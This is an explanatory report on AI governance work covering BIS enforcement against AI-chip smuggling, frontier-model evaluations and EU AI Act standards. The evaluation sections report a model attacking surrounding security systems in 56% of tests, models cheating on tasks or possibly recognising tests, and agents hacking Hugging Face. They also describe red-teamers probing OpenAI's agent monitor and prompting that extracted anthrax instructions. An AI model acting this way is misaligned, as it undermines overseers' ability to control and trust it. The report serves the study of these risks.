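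A freight forwarder then books the shipment and files an export declaration. A customs officer at the port can compare the declaration with the licence and open the crates if something looks wrong. BIS counted 705 detentions of goods and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025, though these cover everything from firearms to aircraft parts. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings on the goods with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that doesn't exist (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). An officer has a chance of catching this only by looking beyond the paperwork and knowing what an AI server looks like.

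### The end-use check

After delivery, BIS staff may visit the Osaka data centre. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes two groups at BIS that share this work. Export compliance specialists, who are in effect intelligence analysts, search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments. Export control officers, most of whom work from embassies and consulates, visit the user to check whether the goods are there and how they are being used.

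The specialist then recommends a rating. A "Favorable" rating closes the matter. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, for example that the goods had gone to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the user wouldn't let the officer in. The specialist should put the company on a watch list if the rating is "Unfavorable" or "Unverified", and an "Unfavorable" rating should also lead to an investigation.

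In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Of these, 54 were pre-licence checks and the rest took place after shipment. Officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. According to the bill in Congress, there were only 11 such officers in 2025, so each averaged nearly 150 checks, or about three a week, often in several countries.

In fiscal 2024, BIS selected 174 of nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for checks, or about one in 10,000. Most exports are harmless and specialists are supposed to pick the suspicious ones, so the low rate is less of a problem than what happened after selection. Auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS selected there over five years were still open. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and for most of the other 76, the specialist hadn't submitted the results to a supervisor. In 13 cases with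 bad ratings, no one had put the Chinese companies on the watch list. Managers learned all this from the auditors, because the tracking system sends no reminders and supervisors have to open each record by hand. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

Users can also fool inspectors. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that inspectors saw dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China. They also cite a December 2025 recording of Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection. Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. He pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say a third defendant is at large in Taiwan. Dummy servers can't run calculations, even if they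 carry genuine stickers, so an export control officer with some technical training could ask the operator to switch on a few servers and use them.

### Investigation and penalty

BIS's special agents investigate suspected violations, often with the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations or customs. BIS can impose civil penalties, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Since 2023 the two have led the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which brings these agencies together with federal prosecutors in major cities, according to Mondaq.

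The case against Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles, shows what evidence prosecutors need. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on a three-count indictment that accuses him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations or the evidence. Prosecutors allege that he told manufacturers the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight forwarders send them on. A packing list showed 27 H100 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China. Investigators also traced more than $176 million that Lui's company received in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. Much of this is work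 for accountants, but prosecutors also need evidence such as the emails, because a criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant broke the rules wilfully.

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that penalties had been "anemic" before the Trump administration. They rose sharply in 2025:

| Calendar year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | $10 million | $108 million |
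| Criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution | $6 million | $216 million |
| Total | $16 million | $324 million |
| Indictments | 112 | 162 |

Most of the rise in administrative penalties came from one settlement, in which Cadence Design Systems, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to pay $95 million. Without it, the total would have been about $13 million, not far above the 2024 total. BIS completed 53 administrative actions in fiscal 2025, so most of them were small. The 65 criminal convictions that year include some for smuggling guns to Mexico and toxins to China. A better figure for AI chips comes from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration.

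The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, has argued that this is too little to deter violations, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. If a seller expects a 20% profit, a fine of twice the value makes the sale unprofitable on average only when the chance of paying it is above 10%. Individuals must also weigh the risk of prison, and the Super Micro defendants face up to 20 years.

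### Is capacity or the text of the rules the tighter limit?

The Lui case suggests that the weakness was in the text of the rule. Exporters didn't need a licence to send these servers to customers in Malaysia or Singapore unless a Chinese company was behind them, so a smuggler with a plausible buyer never had to apply. Extra licensing officers at BIS wouldn't have seen the sales. The November 2026 rule removes much of that problem, since sales to most buyers in those countries now need a licence, but it gives BIS a lot more to read and verify.

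BIS is small for this work. It had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, up from 403 in 2013, according to GAO, and it now has fewer than 200 special agents. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS, more than a tenth of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 BIS wants $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents and 38 engineers who would advise on licences and testify in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

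Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves in fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The enforcement arm cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278 million. But much of that came from a few large settlements, and 290 more agents won't necessarily find more cases like Cadence. Fines are also an odd way to judge the agents, because a rule that everyone obeyed would raise none.

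Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that almost all the money would go to enforcement and little to licensing support. That looks like a mistake now that sales to five more countries need licences. A company that waits months for a decision may give up a legitimate sale, and a tired licensing officer may approve a sale that should be refused.

Extra staff would not have fixed every problem, however. The auditors blamed poor supervision for the 23 missing checks, and a calendar reminder might have prevented several of them. BIS hasn't done long-term workforce planning since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees, including the bureau's key expert on chips, had left in 18 months (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department,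 lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). The Atlantic reported that Commerce had moved some special agents to Lutnick's personal security detail, typically three or four at a time, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Commerce acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against Lutnick.

Senior officials also have to act on what their staff find. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia customer, in 2024. In June 2025 BIS agents inspected its premises with Singapore law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took the lead, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The government didn't put the company on the Entity List until 23 November 2026,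 seventeen months after the inspection. An agency may delay a listing to protect a criminal investigation, so the gap alone doesn't prove neglect. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that other departments supported the listing and that Commerce was in charge of it. Anonymous former officials told CBS News that enforcement officers had reported suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and that no action followed.

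Until November 2026, the main obstacle to controlling chips that went through Southeast Asia was probably the wording of the export rules. Now it is probably the capacity to enforce them, provided that senior officials let their staff use the powers they have. This is a reason for someone choosing a job to prefer licensing and end-use checks over drafting another rule.

### What analysts outside government do

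Journalists, private investigators and think-tank researchers look for the same diversions without access to licences or intelligence, starting with trade records. Customs agencies publish imports and exports by product and country, and companies sell records of individual shipments for some countries. The product codes group AI servers with ordinary computers, so an analyst may look at value per kilogram. An H100 server costs roughly $2,000 a kilogram, far more than an office computer. A jump in shipments of expensive servers to a country with few data centres is a reason to look at who bought them.

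Company registers can identify the buyer. A firm deserves a closer look if it registered three months before a $50 million order, shares an address with a dozen others and has a director who used to sell property. In a Tampa case, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, acted as the buyer of chips bound for China. Registers are less reliable on ownership, because a smuggler can pay someone else to sign as shareholder.

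Satellite images help analysts check the data centres where restricted chips may end up. An analyst can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment and electrical substations, then divide by the consumption of one server to estimate how many servers it could run. Bloomberg reported that operators in western China were building dozens of data centres that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Engadget. That many H100s would need nearly 150 megawatts before cooling. Images can show whether the buildings and power supply exist, but not which chips are inside.

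Estimates of the total number of chips smuggled are very uncertain. Epoch, a research nonprofit, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The largest prosecution, the Super Micro case, involves servers that would hold around 70,000 chips at H100 prices, perhaps a quarter of Epoch's lowest figure.

Outsiders can't demand a company's records or enter its data centre. Often the most useful thing they can write is a short memo to BIS or a congressional committee that names the buyer, the shipment and the address, because an export compliance specialist can add those details directly to the list for a visit.

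## Evaluations: from a test result to a decision

Counting chips can't show whether a model could hack a hospital or help someone make anthrax, so someone has to test the model itself. An evaluation has seven steps: choosing the harm, negotiating access, testing, interpreting the results, briefing the government, publishing, and deciding whether to release, restrict or delay the model. Engineers lead the testing and share the interpretation with people from other professions, who usually lead the other five steps.

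### Choosing the harm

Biology and security specialists lead this step because they know which parts of an attack are hard. Help with the stage where amateurs usually fail could add a lot to the risk, while a recipe that anyone can find in a library adds little. UK AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. The Indian Express describes its staff as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. Four of them sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced instructions for making anthrax. Engineers can automate the prompts, but they need a biologist to judge whether the instructions would work.

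The easiest test to run is a quiz that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that quizzes made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Quiz scores are easy to compare between companies and over time, but someone who can answer questions about viruses may not be able to grow one.

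Security specialists have a similar problem with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps. UK AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

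### Negotiating access

Anyone can test a model on sale, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or the raw record of a model's reasoning. Lawyers lead the negotiations over this access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the terms. Staff from Transluce, a research nonprofit, get six weeks of access from early December 2026 to a few of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two organizations disagree, Transluce can raise the matter with OpenAI's executives and with a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

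The publication terms deserve the closest reading. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. But Transluce may say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

Confidentiality requires more work after both sides have signed an agreement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sorts sensitive information into six levels and limits the most restricted to a few people inside the organisation. A programme manager has to keep track of who may see what, while booking testers and computing time around a launch date that the developer may move.

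### Three successes in ten attempts

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access, published its findings six days later.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack test, it took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

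Ten attempts are very few. If p is the model's true chance of succeeding in one attempt, the ends of a 95% interval for p are the values at which the result would be a rare fluke:

- At p = 0.067, the chance of 3 or more successes in 10 is about 2.5%.
- At p = 0.652, the chance of 3 or fewer successes in 10 is about 2.5%.

So the data fit any success rate from about 7% to 65%. Even at the low end, 6.7%, an attacker who could try ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, provided that the failed attempts didn't alert anyone.

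Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). At these success rates, two equally capable models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the apparent doubling could be due to chance. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network that the earlier one had failed to solve, which is better evidence of progress.

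The interval accounts only for chance, not for the differences between a simulation and a real network, which a security specialist has to explain. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The testers had also directed the model to attack and given it network access. On the other hand, they stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and UK AISI expects the model would have done better with more.

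Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI, which compiled the public evidence on Mythos, cites their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. That argument is a fair warning against panic but weak evidence that either model is harmless, since criminals may need months to make use of a new tool.

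### Briefing and publishing

A policy adviser leads the briefing, and has to reduce all of this to something that a minister can repeat in Parliament without having to correct it later. An adviser could defend these two sentences:

In the AI Security Institute's tests, testers gave Claude Mythos Preview access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. It took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, but with so few attempts its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network had no active defenders, so the result is good evidence of a threat to small, poorly protected organisations whose networks an attacker has already entered. It does not show whether the model could defeat a well-defended network.

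"AI can now hack a company 30% of the time" is shorter, but the adviser couldn't defend the number or the word "company".

Security agencies need a longer briefing, including details that would be dangerous to publish. UK AISI shares some of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Its people can also reach ministers directly. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. In November the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Downing Street published.

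Editors lead the work on the public version. They have to keep the qualifications next to the results, even when leaving them out would make a better headline. UK AISI does this well in its Mythos post, and also advises organisations to install security updates, control who has access and keep comprehensive logs. Sometimes the developer edits the public version too. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the post, and METR disclosed this condition at the top. If a test method proves useful, a standards committee may later turn it into a common requirement.

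### The British and American institutes

UK AISI and CAISI do similar tests on very different budgets.

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Study what advanced AI can do and its effects, and develop and test ways to reduce the risks | Evaluate American and foreign models, and track strategic competition and threats to national security |
| Part of | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
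| Power over developers | None; access is voluntary | None; access is voluntary |
| Staff | About 100 | Fewer |
| Budget | £360 million of government backing, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million in 2026 |
| Vacancies | Eight listed on 12 October 2026 | Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment |

The budget figures aren't directly comparable because the British £360 million isn't an annual sum, but even spread over ten years it would come to about $48 million a year, nearly five times CAISI's budget. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the extra £120 million. The same British budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

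CAISI's access dates from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let its predecessor test major new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported. The two institutes also cooperate.

The job advertised by CAISI combines engineering and policy work. The person hired will "develop, adapt, or execute evaluations of U.S. and foreign AI systems", build software for experiments, and "communicate AI concepts and findings to key government stakeholders". Applicants need IT-related experience and at least a year of specialised work that shows an understanding of machine learning or software engineering. The senior grade also requires experience leading technical teams. A degree can't substitute for any of this experience, but unpaid work counts, so a self-taught programmer who has spent a year on a volunteer AI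 project might qualify, while a recent public policy graduate would not.

The eight vacancies listed at the AI Security Institute on one day in October were no more open to people from other fields. They included a Senior Software Engineer for chemical and biological risks, an Engineering Lead for research on human influence, and an expression of interest in "Technical Roles" on controlling AI agents. The titles Research Director and Workstream Lead for risk modelling leave slightly more room. None of the eight was in a policy, legal or communications team. One day's list doesn't prove that the institute never hires such people, but a lawyer or policy adviser who wants to work on evaluations should probably also look at the parent department, the evaluation nonprofits and the AI companies. Experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours said that one of the most useful skills in this kind of work is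 acting as a "bridge" between technical and policy conversations.

### How a company applies its own threshold

Neither institute can stop a release, so the developer decides. Large developers commit in advance to capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Policy staff typically draft these descriptions with specialists, then help decide whether a particular model meets them.

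OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

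Each adjective narrows the threshold. The network in The Last Ones is not hardened, so a model could complete it every time without meeting either condition. Someone also has to decide how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it gathered evidence and strengthened its protections. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that no one had reported. In assessments led by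 human experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, the first time it had applied the label. A browser and an operating system are arguably not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have read its own text cautiously. A less cautious reading would have let it release the model sooner.

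The designation required OpenAI to judge whether its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough, not to withhold Astra. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI added monitoring that can stop a task midway and limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the monitoring may mistake ordinary customers' legitimate work for misuse, and that when this happens in software that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task will simply stop. Policy staff have to weigh such drawbacks and explain them to the public.

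### Testing by permission

In Astra's case, one company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. Outside evaluators are supposed to check a company's work, but they see only what the company lets them see. UK AISI's researchers, for example, get no information about how developers train their leading models. Governments may also come to depend on the companies they are testing. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving Britain's new biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*.

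Voluntary access has still achieved a fair amount. It let UK AISI publish on Mythos within a week of the announcement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers supplied their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. Evaluators don't need permission to test models that anyone can download, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments of DeepSeek's models done without company involvement. Audits required by law would be a firmer basis for access, but evaluators would still have to negotiate the details.

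In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

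Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay Accenture to assess it, and the two companies already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported.

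OpenAI has offered less. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published principles for outside assessors on 22 September, which included time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months checking whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce wrote that its own access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

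Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) seems right both to welcome the programme, since no one had forced OpenAI to start it, and to conclude that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

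The embedded teams have had little time to produce results, and the best argument for letting them in comes from a shorter project. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several weaknesses that no one involved had known about and that they could not have found by testing a public chatbot.

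### What tests miss

Even with full access, evaluators find it much easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. One success in The Last Ones proves that a model can complete it, but ten failures in a row would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 31%. To bring that upper limit below 1%, testers would need about 370 straight failures, which would take about 37 billion tokens at UK AISI's limit per attempt. An adviser should therefore be much warier of a test that finds no danger than of one that finds some.

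Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result could mean that it behaves well or that it recognised the test. UK AISI is studying whether models can recognise tests. Cheating also makes results harder to interpret. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

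Evaluators respond by combining several kinds of evidence, such as results from new tests that no model has seen, the model's reasoning and its behaviour during training. The need for this evidence is a large part of the case for embedding evaluators, but there is more of it than they can read. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, the outside investigators had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A former detective or intelligence analyst could probably do some of that reading better than the agents, without writing any code.

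## Standards: how a requirement is written and agreed

When UK AISI tested Mythos and OpenAI tested Astra, each chose its own methods and decided what counted as a bad result. A law that covers thousands of companies needs more uniform methods and criteria. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest technical duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must take "appropriate" measures against risks and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Legislators chose a loose word because the same article has to cover both hiring tools and lifts. But an engineer can't test for "appropriate", and a company that guesses wrong could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*.

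A technical standard can make the word somewhat more specific. A harmonised standard is one that a recognised European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then convince the authorities with its own evidence. The EU has written much of its product law this way since 1985.

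### The committees and who sits on them

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021 to write European AI standards. The committee's global counterpart is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. JTC 21 had published 18 documents and SC 42 had published 44 by July 2026, according to the Luxembourg fact sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026).

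Experts normally join either committee through their national standards body. Luxembourg's has 28 delegates who follow both. Employers usually pay for their experts' time, which favours companies that can spare an engineer for several days a month. The EU gives grants to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The grants total about €4.2 million a year for standards of every kind, according to figures the European Commission gave the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Individuals can apply for a fellowship from StandICT, an EU-funded programme whose listed fellows include a convenor working on an AI Act standard.

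The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent, has no national delegations. Its guidance is written by federal employees on its staff, and anyone may comment on a draft without joining anything. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. Americans who want to work on SC 42's standards join a separate committee under the American National Standards Institute, usually at their employer's expense.

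Four jobs do most of the work on a European standard:

- A convenor chairs a working group. In a typical month this means a few long video meetings, calls to the people who object to a clause, and a decision on whether the remaining objections are serious enough to hold up the draft.
- A project editor looks after the text. When comments come in, the editor proposes an answer to each one and rewrites the draft, which can take the whole month.
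- A national delegate collects the views of companies, officials and charities at home and turns them into one position. In a briefing to the Council of the EU, JTC 21 asked national bodies to make sure that their comments reflect national consensus.
- A legal assessor checks drafts against the law. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers at JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit for regulation and compliance. They attend meetings and explain the AI Act, but they don't vote or write the text.

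### From request to citation

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to complete the process. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its systems. The Commission requested it in May 2023, before the Act had passed, along with the other standards for high-risk systems, and amended the request in 2025.

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's international standard on managing AI within an organisation, but the Commission judged it unsuitable, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while in the AI Act it is the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm to people outside the company. A company could therefore manage its own risks well under the ISO standard while its software treated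 job applicants badly. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 also declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

A JTC 21 working group on "operational aspects" drafted EN 18286. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI Act standards and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The draft of EN 18286 went out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. (The letters "prEN" mark a draft.)

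Normally the working group then resolves the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote in which larger countries have more weight. That month CEN and CENELEC had allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this exceptional and temporary. Skipping the formal vote saves months, but comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. JTC 21 seems not to have skipped the vote for EN 18286, since iTeh Standards records a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

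CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July. A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission assesses and cites it. The Commission often hires outside consultants for the assessment, but for AI it uses its own staff, who work through a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. They passed EN 18286, and the Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Companies that follow the standard are now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

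### Writing one clause

The AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's purpose. Suppose a working group wants to turn this into a requirement for software that screens job applications. The project editor might propose:

*Before sale, the provider shall test the system on at least 1,500 qualified applicants from each age group. The share of qualified applicants whom the system rejects shall not differ between any two groups by more than 5 percentage points, measured at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.*

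"Shall" makes this a requirement, while "should" would make it only a recommendation. The number 1,500 comes from statistics. If the software wrongly rejects about 20% of qualified applicants in every group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of n applicants is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / n)

With 400 applicants in each group, the margin is about 5.5 points, so even software that treated both groups identically would fail. With 1,500 in each group, the margin is about 2.9 points, and such software would pass about 86% of the time.

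A software company would probably try to replace the 5 points with "a limit that the provider sets and documents", and the 1,500 with "a sufficient number". It could reasonably argue that a small firm selling software for hiring harbour pilots may never find 1,500 qualified applicants over 60, and that a limit designed for hiring would look odd in one of JTC 21's main standards, which apply to every sector.

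A consumer group might want a limit of 2 points, a separate test for disabled applicants and publication of the results. With this lower limit, an even-handed system would have to be tested on about 9,400 applicants in each group to have the same 86% chance of passing.

A regulator would probably care most that an inspector could repeat the test. Its amendment might require the company to keep the test data and the exact version of the software. It would also define "qualified", perhaps by the judgement of two recruiters who haven't seen the software's scores. Otherwise a company could count as qualified only the people its software had accepted, and so never record a wrongful rejection.

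The Commission's checklist would settle some of this. It requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to use reproducible tests, so the company's amendment would probably fail and the regulator's would help. It also calls for requirements on the product rather than on the company's competence or resources, which could count against a duty to publish. But it doesn't specify whether the limit should be 5 points or 2.

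### Late standards and a later law

EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard published for the AI Act in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026). The others were at various stages:

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry opened in May 2026, eight months late; publication planned for January 2027 |
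| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | Enquiry opened in May 2026, 15 months late; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency and human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias and the quality of datasets | In development |

The dates for cybersecurity and logging come from iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*. They are only plans, and the catalogue once listed January 2027 for EN 18286, which came out six months before that date.

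The Commission had originally asked for all the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025. JTC 21 missed both deadlines, but the first gave it only 23 months. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. EN 18286 took about three and a half years from request to citation, which was quick by comparison. Much of the fault therefore lies with the timetable, which gave JTC 21 about a third of the usual time to agree on a new and disputed subject.

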